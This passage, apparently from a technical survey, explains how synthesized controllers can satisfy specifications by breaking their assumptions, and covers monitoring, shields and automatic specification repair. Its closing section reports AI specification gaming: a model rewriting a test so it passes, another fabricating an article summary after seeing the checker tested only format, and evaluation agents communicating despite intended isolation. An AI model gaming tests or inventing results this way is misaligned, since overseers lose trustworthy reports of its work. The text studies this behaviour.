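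The pump's no-overlap assumption passes all three of Anand and colleagues' tests, although it is probably false in a real mine. It is sufficient, and it is implementable because it mentions only inputs, which the controller cannot affect. It is also permissive, because whenever high water and methane coincide, the pump breaks one of its two rules at the next step.

Choosing a weaker assumption reduces this risk, because it holds in every environment where the stronger one holds and perhaps in others. Brenguier also lets the user supply scenarios, behaviours that the finished system must allow, to help choose among optimal assumptions. The scenarios can rule out assumptions that are too strong, but someone has to know which ones occur.

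A permissive assumption is also useful when it turns out to be false. Every behaviour that meets the specification satisfies the assumption, so whenever the assumption fails, the specification fails too, whatever the system does. This follows from the definition, although Anand and colleagues had a different purpose in mind. For example, if high water and methane sometimes coincide, one of the pump's rules has to change. We would learn much less from finding that `G ¬methane` is false, because a controller can cope with methane as long as the water is low.

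A mined assumption is therefore most useful as a question for someone who knows the environment. A mine engineer can answer "Can there be methane while the water is high?" without knowing temporal logic, and the person who wrote the rules might not have thought to ask it. Chatterjee and colleagues list insight into the specification among the uses of their assumptions. But the weakest assumption is not always the best one to ask about. Most people could say whether their clients ever cancel, but few could say whether the arbiter's sixth candidate is true of those clients.

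Assumptions that use "eventually" are also hard to check, because no finite log can refute them. People asked whether a client will eventually stop cancelling will almost always say yes. It is more useful to ask for the longest run of cancels anyone has seen, and then write a deadline into the specification.

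## Systems that meet a specification by breaking its assumptions

Someone who knows the environment can say whether an assumption usually holds, but the finished system may be able to make it fail. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard for a win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

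The plain implication from assumptions to guarantees is true whenever an assumption fails, so a system can meet its specification either by meeting the guarantees or, vacuously, by making an assumption false.

One response is to accept only implementable assumptions, as Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) do in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*. But this excludes many useful assumptions about people and other machines, because a robot can nearly always obstruct someone.

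A small arbiter shows how the loophole works:

```
assumptions:  GF request                            (requests keep coming)
              G (request → X (¬request W grant))    (no new request before a grant)
guarantee:    G (request → X grant)                 (a grant follows at the next step)
```

Under the plain implication, an arbiter that never grants anything is correct. After the first request, the second assumption forbids another request until there is a grant, so the requests stop, which violates the first assumption.

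The strict reading of GR(1) rules out this arbiter because it breaks a step rule before the environment has broken any. But Bloem and colleagues point out that the loophole reopens if the guarantee becomes `G (request → F grant)`, because the arbiter can then put off the grant forever without breaking a step rule.

Assumptions that look harmless separately can also create a loophole together. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that must patrol two rooms connected by a door. The specification assumes that the door is always eventually open, and that it never opens while the robot stands just inside it. If the robot stands there forever, the door can't open, so the first assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol. An engineer could add an exception for this case, but Ehlers and colleagues warn that such cases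 can be numerous and hard to find.

### The robot in the maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce such systems. Their example is a maze with three columns and two rows, which a robot shares with a moving obstacle:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Robot's goal | | Obstacle's goal |
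| **Lower row** | Obstacle's goal and starting cell | | Robot's goal and starting cell |

Walls separate the two rows in the left and right columns, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column. At each step, the obstacle moves by at most one cell, and then the robot moves by at most one cell. Neither can enter an occupied cell.

The robot has to keep visiting both its goals, which it could not do if the obstacle stayed in the middle column forever. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot, which keeps visiting its own two goals and so always eventually leaves the middle column.

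The intended strategy uses this assumption as follows:

1. The robot waits in the lower right cell until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
2. It moves to the lower middle cell and waits until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. It moves to the upper middle cell and then to its goal in the upper left.
4. It returns to the lower right in the same way, once the obstacle has gone back down.

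Majumdar and colleagues gave the specification to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, and got a different strategy. If the obstacle moves at once, the robot waits until the obstacle is in the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there, so the obstacle can never visit that goal again. If the obstacle doesn't move at once, the robot moves to the lower middle cell and stays there, which traps the obstacle in its corner. In both cases the robot never reaches the upper left, but it meets the specification because the assumption about the obstacle is false.

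### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues leave the specification as it is and add a condition on the strategy. They call a strategy non-conflicting if, after every finite history it allows, the environment can still fulfil its recurring assumptions. In symbols:

```
pfx(L(f))  =  pfx(L(f) ∩ A)

L(f)  =  all infinite plays that can occur when the system follows strategy f
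A     =  all infinite plays that satisfy the recurring assumptions
pfx   =  the set of all finite beginnings of those plays
```

Every finite beginning of a play under *f* must be extendable, still under *f*, to a play in which the assumptions hold. The strategy from slugs fails this condition, because once the robot has parked, no continuation lets the obstacle visit both its goals again and again.

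Checking traces one at a time cannot show whether a strategy is non-conflicting, because a conflicting strategy can produce the same trace as a non-conflicting one. Suppose the obstacle never leaves its starting cell and the robot waits in the lower right forever. The intended strategy allows this trace, and under it the obstacle could have moved at any time and reached both its goals. Another strategy might produce the same trace but block the lower middle cell as soon as the obstacle entered the upper row. The obstacle could then never return to its first goal, so only the intended strategy is non-conflicting.

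An engineer therefore can't get the same effect by adding another LTL guarantee, because LTL formulas describe single traces. Expressing the condition requires a logic that can also describe alternative continuations. For a single recurring assumption *a*, the condition is `AG EF a`, which means that from every state that can arise (`AG`), some continuation leads to a state where *a* holds (`EF`).

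The synthesis algorithm needs one more loop. For one recurring assumption and one recurring guarantee, the old and new calculations are:

```
old:  νZ. μY. νX.       (Gua ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Asm ∩ Pre(X))
new:  νZ. μY. νX. μW.   (Gua ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (¬Asm ∩ CondPre(W, X \ Asm))
```

`Gua` and `Asm` are the sets of states where the guarantee and the assumption hold. The symbol ν marks a loop that starts with all states and deletes some, and μ marks one that starts with none and adds some. As in the safety game, `Pre(Z)` contains the states from which the system can force the next state into Z. Each line accepts three kinds of state:

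- states where the guarantee holds and the game can safely continue
- states from which the system can force the game closer to the guarantee
- waiting states, where the assumption does not currently hold.

In the old version, the system may wait in a state if it can keep the game in states where the assumption is false. This condition does not distinguish waiting for an obstacle that is free to move from trapping it. `CondPre` also requires a path from the waiting state towards the guarantee, although the system may need the environment's help to follow it.

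A system that can meet its guarantees without the environment's help might still block the environment from fulfilling the assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues therefore check whether meeting the guarantees always involves fulfilling the assumptions. If it does not, they add the assumptions that could go unfulfilled to the guarantees. This does not require anything impossible of the system, because it has to meet its guarantees only when all the assumptions hold.

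With states handled as sets, the worst-case cost grows no faster than in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. For programs that list states one by one, the new method is theoretically slower than the old one. Majumdar and colleagues timed both on larger mazes, and on a second version in which the obstacle can move two cells per step and jump over the robot, so that nothing can trap it:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Original, old method | Original, new method | No trapping, old method | No trapping, new method |
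|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s | 50 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s | 1,513 states, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s | 744 states, under 1 s | 2,318 states, 4 s |
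| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

In the original maze, the old method blocked the obstacle every time. Its strategies are tiny because the robot has no more decisions to make once it has parked, so the old method's speed there means little. The version without trapping is a fairer comparison because both methods have to do the actual task. The new method took 4 to 27 times as long as the old one in the three mazes where both needed at least a second, but these are all variations on a single maze. The other three benchmarks had no recurring conditions, so the two methods gave the same results.

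The condition also has a hidden assumption, which Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. It requires only that some route to the obstacle's goals stays open, and assumes that the obstacle can use it. Suppose the obstacle has reached the upper row and needs to go back to the lower left to recharge its battery, but the robot is waiting in the lower middle cell and blocks the way. The strategy still counts as non-conflicting, because the model doesn't include a battery.

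### Ranking the outcomes

Bloem and colleagues trace the problem to how synthesis ranks the possible outcomes. They give each outcome a score, in which only the order matters:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Guarantees preferred | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
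| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain implication, the robot that parks in the maze gets the highest score. The second ranking favours systems that meet their guarantees, but a system that can't meet them still scores better if it breaks an assumption. The third reverses this and suits cases where the environment consists of other components that also have to work, so a broken assumption is a failure elsewhere in the same product.

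Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized system. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, and as far as possible when they don't. It should keep trying when it cannot force success, and it should allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions. Specifying only that the assumptions imply the guarantees achieves just the first goal. Bloem and colleagues reviewed eleven approaches and concluded that none achieved all four.

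One of those approaches, assume-guarantee synthesis, constructs two components together. Each must work with any version of the other that meets the other's specification, so neither can succeed by making the other fail. Under this requirement, there may be no solution even when the two could work together.

In one example, the first component must keep sending a signal, but never at two steps in a row. The second must repeat the signal one step later and must never be silent for two steps in a row. Both can meet their requirements if the first sends its signal every second step. But the first may also send it every third step, and then no version of the second component can meet both of its requirements.

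### Levels of cooperation

In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer give the system's guarantees priority but say the system should not obstruct the environment unnecessarily. Their example is a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's commands and has to keep the total force free of jitter. It can do this only if the pilot's commands are well behaved, but the pilot also reacts to the added forces. The stabilizer could therefore meet its specification by adding forces that provoke the pilot into erratic commands.

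They define 14 levels of cooperation, each combining conditions that the system enforces with conditions that must always remain possible. Another example shows why one level isn't enough. An IT company has a contract to deal with a customer's broken computer, and must eventually either deliver a new computer or get the old one working and supply free printing materials. The contract assumes that traffic blockades always clear eventually and that a technician who can reach the computer will eventually fix it, but the company can also block the road itself.

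| Company's behaviour | Does it meet the guarantee? | Can the assumptions still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | Not once the computer has broken | No |
| Blocks the road but keeps delivering printing materials | Only if the computer recovers by itself | No |
| Sends a technician with printing materials and leaves the road open | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Yes |
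| Blocks the road but keeps delivering new computers | Always | No |
| Keeps delivering new computers and leaves the road open | Always | Yes |

All five behaviours satisfy the plain implication. The fourth fulfils the contract unconditionally but still obstructs everyone else on the road, so meeting the guarantees doesn't by itself make a system cooperative. The levels of the third and fourth behaviours are incomparable because the third favours the assumptions and the fourth favours the guarantees, so an engineer has to decide which matters more in the application.

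The synthesis program looks for the highest level that the system can enforce. The finished system also moves up a level during operation if the environment's behaviour allows it. In the worst case, the computation required grows no faster than for ordinary LTL synthesis. In practice, synthesis can take longer and produce larger systems because the program must handle larger automata.

Ehlers and colleagues developed a version for GR(1) that needs less computation and covers one form of cooperation, in which at every point some continuation must fulfil both the assumptions and the guarantees. This is close to the condition that Majumdar and colleagues later used, but it also covers the environment's step rules. Their program changes the standard algorithm by removing every system move that would leave the environment without a legal reply, and by requiring a path from every winning state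 to each of the environment's goals. The finished controller works through the environment's goals as well as its own, and skips any that the environment doesn't help it reach.

In a test with a robot and a moving obstacle on a 15-by-8 grid, the standard controller often drove towards the obstacle instead of its own goal and trapped the obstacle in a corner. A cooperative controller can corner the obstacle only temporarily. Computing the cooperative controller took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.8 for the standard one. In a 32-by-32 maze with about two million positions, it took 464 seconds instead of 28 and almost three times as much memory.

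Some specifications have no cooperative controller, for example when nothing can stop the environment from moving into a position where it has no legal moves. Ehlers and colleagues suggest using a standard controller in these cases and switching to a cooperative one if the game reaches a position that allows it. Until the switch, the standard controller can still meet the specification by breaking its assumptions.

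### Well-separation

All these methods change how a program constructs the system, but engineers can instead check the assumptions for loopholes before synthesis. The assumptions are well-separated if no system can force the environment to violate them from any reachable state. The idea goes back to a 2010 paper by Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli. Well-separation is stricter than implementability, which requires only that the environment can satisfy the assumptions if it chooses its moves well from the start. The maze's assumptions fail this check, but the mine pump's pass because the environment can always satisfy them by sending neither high water nor methane.

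The user guide to Spectra, a synthesis tool from Tel Aviv University, gives an example with a cargo robot like the Lego forklift. Two of its five assumptions are:

```
GF atStation                                  (the robot always eventually finds a station)
G (stop → (X atStation ↔ atStation))          (the reading stays the same while the robot stands still)
```

A robot that stops away from a station and never moves again makes the first assumption false. On the real forklift, a faulty sensor reading violated the second assumption. Here the sensor works perfectly, and that assumption gives the robot its loophole.

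The other three assumptions describe the cargo sensor, and two of them let the robot escape its obligations even more quickly. One is that the sensor detects cargo at the step after the robot drops it, and the other is that the sensor is clear at the step after the robot backs up. If the robot drops cargo and backs up at the same time, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions at the next step. From then on, the specification requires nothing of the robot, even under the strict reading of GR(1).

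Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, present a program that detects specifications that are not well-separated, meaning that a system can force its environment to violate the assumptions. The program also computes a strategy the system could use to force the violation, and a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions responsible for it. They evaluated the program on 79 specifications and found that the problem was common.

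In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students through a semester of writing specifications for simulated robots and traffic lights, and again found systems that met a specification by breaking its assumptions. From 599 versions of 88 specifications and the students' messages, they concluded that this is one of several problems that keep reactive synthesis from fulfilling its promise.

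If the assumptions are well-separated, an ordinary synthesis program cannot produce a system that meets its specification by forcing the environment to violate them. Somebody has to rewrite the assumptions that fail the check, though, and the new ones may be less useful. For the cargo robot, an engineer could replace the first assumption with `GF (atStation ∨ stop)`, so that standing still no longer violates it. But a robot that has to keep stopping for obstacles would then have no assurance of ever finding another station.

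In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) avoid this rewriting by synthesizing "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would allow them to. They also offer faster ways to detect the problem.

All these remedies account for a system's influence on its environment only where the formulas describe it. In Ye and Ruess's factory cell, for example, a real controller could break one of the mined assumptions by never opening the gripper. A well-separation check would miss this because the formulas treat the arm's state as an input.

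A synthesis program can't design a system to exploit an influence that its formulas leave out, but the finished system might still exploit it by accident. The research on synthesis does not cover systems that learn by trial and error, such as trained AI systems that game their tests. These could discover such an influence even if nobody had modelled it. For the flight stabilizer, the checks would expose the loophole only if the formulas described how the pilot reacts to the added forces.

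## What happens when an assumption fails during operation

Assumptions can also fail without any action by the system, as when methane seeps into the mine while the water is high. A synthesis program computes responses only to inputs that the assumptions permit. After any other input, the specification requires nothing, so the controller does whatever its code happens to do, as the forklift did after its false sensor readings. When high water and methane coincide, even a pump controller built to keep its guarantees would have to break one.

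Georgescu and colleagues (2026) describe two synthesis methods that limit the damage in advance. One assigns each violation a penalty and keeps the total penalty for the system's errors below a fixed multiple of the environment's. The other produces controllers that tolerate glitches of up to *k* steps if at least *b* normal steps separate them. The second method would suit a flickering sensor, but not a mine where methane and high water regularly coincide. To cope with a lasting change, a system must first detect it.

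### What a monitor can detect

A monitor compares the signals with the assumptions while the system runs. How much evidence it needs depends on the form of the assumption:

| Assumption about the mine | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|
| High water and methane never coincide | One step with both |
| Two steps of pumping clear the water | Two steps of pumping, then a step with high water |
| There will always be another gas-free interval of two steps | No finite record |
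| Every 50 consecutive steps include a gas-free interval of two steps | 50 steps without such an interval |

The first two are safety properties. The third is a liveness property, and the fourth is the same assumption with a deadline. For assumptions without a deadline, Georgescu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the monitor issue a warning if the expected event has not occurred for many steps. Engineers then know that the assumption may be false, though the warning does not prove it.

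Choosing the deadline is difficult. In the simulated mine used in the experiments, methane clears with probability 1/4 at each step and returns with probability 1/6, so a leak lasts four steps on average and a new one begins about every ten steps. The assumption that every leak eventually ends is true with probability 1. But about one leak in 315 lasts longer than 20 steps, so a 20-step deadline would be missed roughly once in 3,000 steps. A 40-step deadline would be missed only about once in a million steps, but the monitor would then stay silent through 40 steps of methane, during which the mine could flood.

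A monitor also depends on its sensors. A false reading from the station sensor would have made the forklift's monitor report a broken assumption even though the robot had not moved. And a monitor cannot check a condition it has no signal for, such as the tailwind at Warsaw.

Even a correct alarm can come too late. The no-overlap assumption fails when high water and methane coincide, and by then the pump is certain to break a rule. An earlier warning would need another measurement, such as a methane concentration that is rising but still below the danger level.

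### Deriving assumptions that can be monitored

Sanjit Seshia, who co-invented the template method for mining assumptions, makes monitoring a requirement from the start. In *Introspective Environment Modeling* (2019), he considers autonomous systems whose environments are too complicated to model by hand. Engineers may be unable to predict which objects and agents the system will meet, let alone what they will do.

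Seshia therefore starts from the system, which the engineers do know. A program analyses it and derives assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the system to operate correctly and that a monitor can check efficiently during operation. He formalises this as a general problem and describes a solution to a simplified version, for planning with temporal logic.

For example, analyzing the mine pump's two rules reveals the no-overlap assumption without requiring any knowledge of mines. The controller already receives both signals, so it can check this assumption at every step. The assumption that there will always be another gas-free interval would fail the second condition unless somebody gave it a deadline.

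This approach ensures that the system can detect when the assumption is false, but it doesn't establish that the assumption is true. It also has the same limitation as the realizability test, so analysing the pump's two rules would not produce the drainage assumption. The engineers still have to decide what the system should do after an alarm.

### Shields for learning agents

That decision is particularly important in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward and may try dangerous ones in the process. A shield is a component that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would violate the specification.

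A program can build a shield from the winning region of the synthesis game. The shield permits every action that keeps the game inside this region, so the agent can still learn, for example, to pump while electricity is cheap.

Georgescu and colleagues point out that a shield only keeps recurring goals achievable. If the specification requires the agent to visit a place repeatedly, the shield blocks moves that would make this impossible, but it cannot make the agent go there.

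The shield's rule for permitting actions is an implication, like the specification, so the shield permits every action once the environment breaks a step rule. Georgescu and colleagues add that leaving the assumptions out of a shield's specification only makes them implicit. If a hidden assumption fails, the shield may block harmless actions or prevent the agent from finishing its task.

### Repairing a shield while it runs

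Their system, RepairRL, replaces the shield when an assumption fails. It uses the synthesis tool Spectra and a repair method that Titus Buckworth, Dalal Alrajeh and colleagues published in 2023:

1. An engineer writes the initial assumptions and guarantees, and Spectra computes the winning region for the first shield.
2. A monitor checks every step against the assumptions. If one fails, RepairRL pauses the agent and saves the events that led to the violation.
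3. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit those events. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples.
4. Spectra tests whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, RepairRL leaves them alone.
5. If they are not, Spectra produces a counter-strategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees so that the resulting behaviour no longer counts as a violation. This may take several rounds.
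6. Spectra computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

For the pump, the learning program drops the no-overlap assumption and then has to weaken the high-water rule so that it applies only when there is no methane.

### The mine-pump experiment

Georgescu and colleagues tested RepairRL in a simulated mine where high water and methane never occurred together during training but could during testing. The reward penalized electricity use, pump switching and high water. They trained each agent for 200,000 steps, tested it over 20 episodes, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

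An episode counted as a success only if the controller never broke the methane rule or the weakened high-water rule. The reward was always negative because it consisted entirely of costs:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in test | Reward in test | Actions replaced in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized from the original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 | – |
| Synthesized from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | – |
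| Agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | – |
| Agent with a static shield | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Agent with RepairRL's adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |

The static shield enforced both original rules where it could and let the agent choose where they conflicted. In additional measurements, the agent spent about 99% of the test in states where the rules did not conflict. It never broke the high-water rule, but it broke the methane rule in every episode. The agent lost reward for high water but not for pumping in methane. So the reward made the agent's choice predictable even though the specification left it undefined, and the agent chose the more dangerous of the two options.

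The adaptive shield prevented this with a small loss of reward, and it replaced about half as many of the agent's actions. But the definition of success favours the adaptive shield, which enforces exactly the weakened rules that the test measures. No controller could have kept both original rules in an episode where high water and methane coincided. The controller synthesized from the repaired specification also succeeded every time, so an engineer who had known about the overlap could have achieved the same compliance without repair during operation. The adaptive shield's advantage over that controller was its higher reward.

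### The Seaquest experiment

The second experiment used a modified version of the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots at enemies while its oxygen runs down. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, the submarine began to use two units per step once its oxygen level dropped to 48 out of 64.

All the shielded agents kept the submarine supplied with oxygen throughout training, while the agent without a shield did so in only 19% of episodes. In the test, the static shield failed every time, and a cruder shield that ignored depth succeeded in about 1% of episodes. The adaptive shield and a shield built in advance for the faster rate always succeeded. Their average rewards were 59 and 76 respectively, a difference well within the variation between the five random seeds.

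Faster oxygen use also puts some divers out of reach. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so a return trip to the deepest divers, at a depth of 92, takes 46 steps. At two units of oxygen per step, that trip would use 92 units, but the tank holds only 64. A return trip to the next-deepest group, at a depth of 68, would use 68 units of oxygen, which is also too much. In one logged repair, RepairRL removed the goals of rescuing these two groups and kept the other two rescue goals. That was sensible, but it doesn't affect the reported success rate, which covers only the oxygen rule.

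This surprise was also easier to handle than it might seem. The full specification already had a signal for the faster rate and a rule for what happens when it is on. It also contained an assumption that the signal would not come on at any of the oxygen levels. RepairRL only had to delete this assumption for one level, without having to discover that oxygen could run down faster. In both experiments, the engineers had supplied every signal that the repair needed.

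### Adding a skill to a robot

*INPROVF* tries to make a specification realizable again by finding new skills that would let the robot finish its original task, rather than by weakening a guarantee. In one example, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The specification assumes that the cup can become full or empty only on a table, and it forbids an empty cup in a certain area. During a run, the cup becomes empty in the robot's gripper as the robot heads into that area.

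A language model receives a plain-English description of the workspace, the controller's behaviour and the violation. It then proposes new skills, specifying each skill's starting conditions, intermediate states and result. A program checks the format and tests whether the task is realizable with the new skills. If it isn't, the program uses the counter-strategy to describe what went wrong and prompts the model again. In the cup example, the new skill takes the robot back the way it came, so that it can put the cup on the loading table, wait until the cup is full and resume the task.

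The model is used for speed, because an earlier method that used only formal techniques could not handle large numbers of states. The realizability test rejects any suggestion that would leave the task impossible. The team demonstrated the system on 12 violations, with different workspaces and tasks.

But each new skill adds its own assumptions, because the test uses a simplified map of the workspace. If an obstacle missing from the map blocks the new route, the robot gets stuck even though the proof is still valid.

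### Four ways to repair the bus arbiter

A failed assumption may have many possible repairs, and the first one that passes the realizability test may discard more than necessary. Georgescu and colleagues (2026) show this with the bus arbiter that a third party can lock. Two clients send requests `r1` and `r2`, the arbiter answers with grants `g1` and `g2`, and `a` is true when the bus is available. The arbiter has four guarantees:

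```
guarantee 1:   G (r1 → F g1)
guarantee 2:   G (r2 → F g2)
guarantee 3:   G (¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))     (no grants while the bus is locked)
guarantee 4:   G (¬g1 ∨ ¬g2)            (never two grants at once)
```

The original assumption is `G a`, that nobody ever locks the bus. Suppose that somebody does, at a step when there are no requests. The possible repairs include:

| Repair | New assumption | Guarantees lost |
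|---|---|---|
| The 2023 method | None | Guarantee 3 |
| First alternative | `G ((g1 ∨ g2) → a)` | None |
| Second alternative | `GF a` | None |
| Final result of the 2026 method | `GF a`, and `G (a ∨ (¬r1 ∧ ¬r2 ∧ ¬g1 ∧ ¬g2))` | None |

The 2023 method drops both the assumption and guarantee 3. The resulting arbiter ignores `a` and may grant access while the bus is locked, so the lock has no effect.

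The first alternative is guarantee 3 in another form, although it appears to have no drawbacks. "If the bus is locked, there is no grant" and "if there is a grant, the bus is available" are contrapositives, so they are true in the same cases. The repair therefore assumes what the arbiter was supposed to ensure.

Suppose client 1 makes a request and the bus then stays locked forever. If the arbiter never grants access, the new assumption holds and the arbiter violates guarantee 1. If it grants access, it violates guarantee 3 and the assumption at the same step. The specification is therefore realizable only if breaking the assumption excuses the arbiter from its guarantees. The same loophole lets a robot succeed by trapping an obstacle.

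The second alternative, `GF a`, does not have this flaw. The 2023 method could not find it because its search did not include changing "always" to "eventually". However, no finite record can refute `GF a`, although one locked step was enough to refute the old assumption. Unless the assumption includes a deadline, someone could lock the bus permanently and both clients would wait forever without the monitor detecting a violation.

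The final result adds an assumption that nobody locks the bus while there is a request or a grant. The only evidence for this is that the one locked step in the record had no requests. The first request during a lock will break the assumption.

### Rules for choosing a repair

The 2026 method produces such assumptions because of how it ranks repairs:

- If two repairs have the same assumptions, it prefers the one with stronger guarantees.
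- If they have the same guarantees, it prefers the one with stronger assumptions.
- If neither set of guarantees implies the other, it ranks neither repair above the other, and someone who knows the application should choose.

The second rule contradicts the usual advice to assume as little as possible. Georgescu and colleagues defend it on the grounds that more unexpected behaviour may follow. In one of their examples, either `G (a ∨ b)` or `GF a` is sufficient, but `GF (a ∨ b)`, the strongest GR(1) formula they found that covers both, is not. Someone who adopts one of the first two and later observes behaviour that only the other permits may have to weaken the assumption so far that a guarantee must be dropped too. Making the smallest change that fits the evidence keeps both assumptions available.

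The drawback of stronger assumptions is that they fail more often. Each failure leaves the system without guarantees until the repair is finished, which is more serious in a mine than in a simulation.

They compared the method with a baseline that simply deletes the violated assumption and as few guarantees as possible:

| Case | Unexpected event | Specifications explored | Guarantees that the baseline deletes |
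|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | Someone locks the bus | 831 | No grants while the bus is locked |
| Lift | All three buttons are on at once | 21 | None |
| Traffic light, one road | A car does not move at green while police are present | 12 | The road is always eventually free of cars |
| Traffic lights, two roads | Two waiting cars disappear while their lights are red | 21 | None |
| Mine pump | High water and methane coincide | 4,571 | The high-water rule or the methane rule |

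By the paper's own criteria, the new method gave a better result than the baseline in all five cases. The improvement is real for the traffic light on one road. The repaired specification assumes that cars move at green unless police are present, and that they eventually move regardless. These assumptions fit the observation and preserve the guarantee.

The lift example is less convincing. The baseline deleted the assumption that all three buttons are never on at once, and kept every guarantee. The new method replaced it with an assumption that allows this only when the lift is on the first floor and another input signal, `c`, is off, because that was the situation in the record. This repair ranks higher because its assumption is stronger, but the assumption will fail the next time all three buttons are on while the lift is on another floor.

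Georgescu and colleagues say the search is also too slow to run during operation, so engineers would have to anticipate failures and prepare the repairs beforehand.

### Repairs that weaken safety

An automatic repair can make a specification realizable by dropping the rule that protected people. The formal definition of a repair allows this, since a specification with no assumptions or guarantees fits every observation and is always realizable. The preference rules partly address the problem by ranking this empty repair below any that preserves more of the guarantees under the same assumptions, but they don't account for which guarantee matters most. Georgescu and colleagues point out that if the pump's signals were named `a`, `b` and `c`, nothing in the formulas would indicate that the methane rule should take priority over the high-water rule. Their third rule therefore leaves the choice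 to a person.

In the evaluation, however, a final step merged the 17 preferred repairs for the pump into a single specification, and they count it as an advantage that nobody had to choose between the rules. The paper's abstract and its comparison of the five cases state that this repair preserves all the original guarantees. But the specification printed in the appendix leaves the high-water rule unchanged and weakens the methane rule:

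```
assumption:     G (pump → (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane))
methane rule:   G (methane → (X ¬pump ∨ X (highwater ∧ methane)))
```

The pump may now run after a step with methane, but only if high water and methane occur together at the next step. A second formula requires only that the pump eventually stop after methane.

Working through the game by hand reveals a worse problem. The specification is realizable only because the controller can break the new assumption by doing something dangerous, which is to switch the pump on while methane is present. Suppose high water and methane coincide at step 5. If the controller leaves the pump off, both may be gone at step 6, but the high-water rule then requires the pump to be on and the methane rule requires it to be off. The controller can avoid this conflict only by switching the pump on at step 5, despite the methane. That makes the new assumption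 false and releases the controller from all its guarantees.

The cooperative synthesis method of Ehlers and colleagues would expose this fault. It rules out switching the pump on at step 5 because doing so leaves the environment with no legal move. The repaired specification is unrealizable without that action, so a repair program that used this stricter test would have to keep searching.

RepairRL instead weakened the high-water rule, which was the safer choice. That choice depends on a human judgement about the danger of methane, although Georgescu and colleagues describe the repair process as autonomous. RepairRL records every assumption and guarantee it changes, so an engineer can examine the repair afterwards. For future work, the 2026 paper suggests letting people rank the guarantees in advance, but warns that people may not know a large industrial specification well enough to do so.

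## Specification gaming by AI systems as a failure of assumptions

Synthesis programs find loopholes in formulas. Most AI agents learn from rewards and get their instructions in plain language, but they too sometimes satisfy an objective or test as written while defeating its purpose. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. If hidden assumptions cause much of it, methods for finding those assumptions should help prevent it.

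In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) drew on a collection of about 60 examples. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the robot's behavior to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, and add that such assumptions are usually "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

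### Three ways for an assumption to fail

**The agent makes the assumption false.** The assumption holds when the agent starts and would have kept holding had the agent acted differently. The maze robot that traps its obstacle is an example from synthesis. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) documents one from AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told to make a piece of software pass its tests without changing them. Passing a test is evidence about the software only if the test is still the one its author wrote. One test required two items to be different objects, and the model passed it by rewriting it to require that they be the same object.

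Sometimes a specification's assumption is false from the start. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a set of small tasks, each in its own text file. The instructions assumed that every file contained a task, but the researchers had left one empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the program that would check its answers, saw that it checked only their format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reported a far more serious case, in which OpenAI's evaluation agents were meant to be isolated from one another but had been able to communicate, and many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks.

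**A signal stops tracking what it stood for.** At Warsaw, the load on the landing gear stopped indicating whether the aircraft was on the ground. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases from machine learning, retells a similar story about a robot claw. People compared short video clips of the claw and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from only one angle, from which some positions looked like a grasp without being one. The claw learned to hover in such a position, between the camera and the object. It did not tamper with the camera or the evaluators. Its developers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

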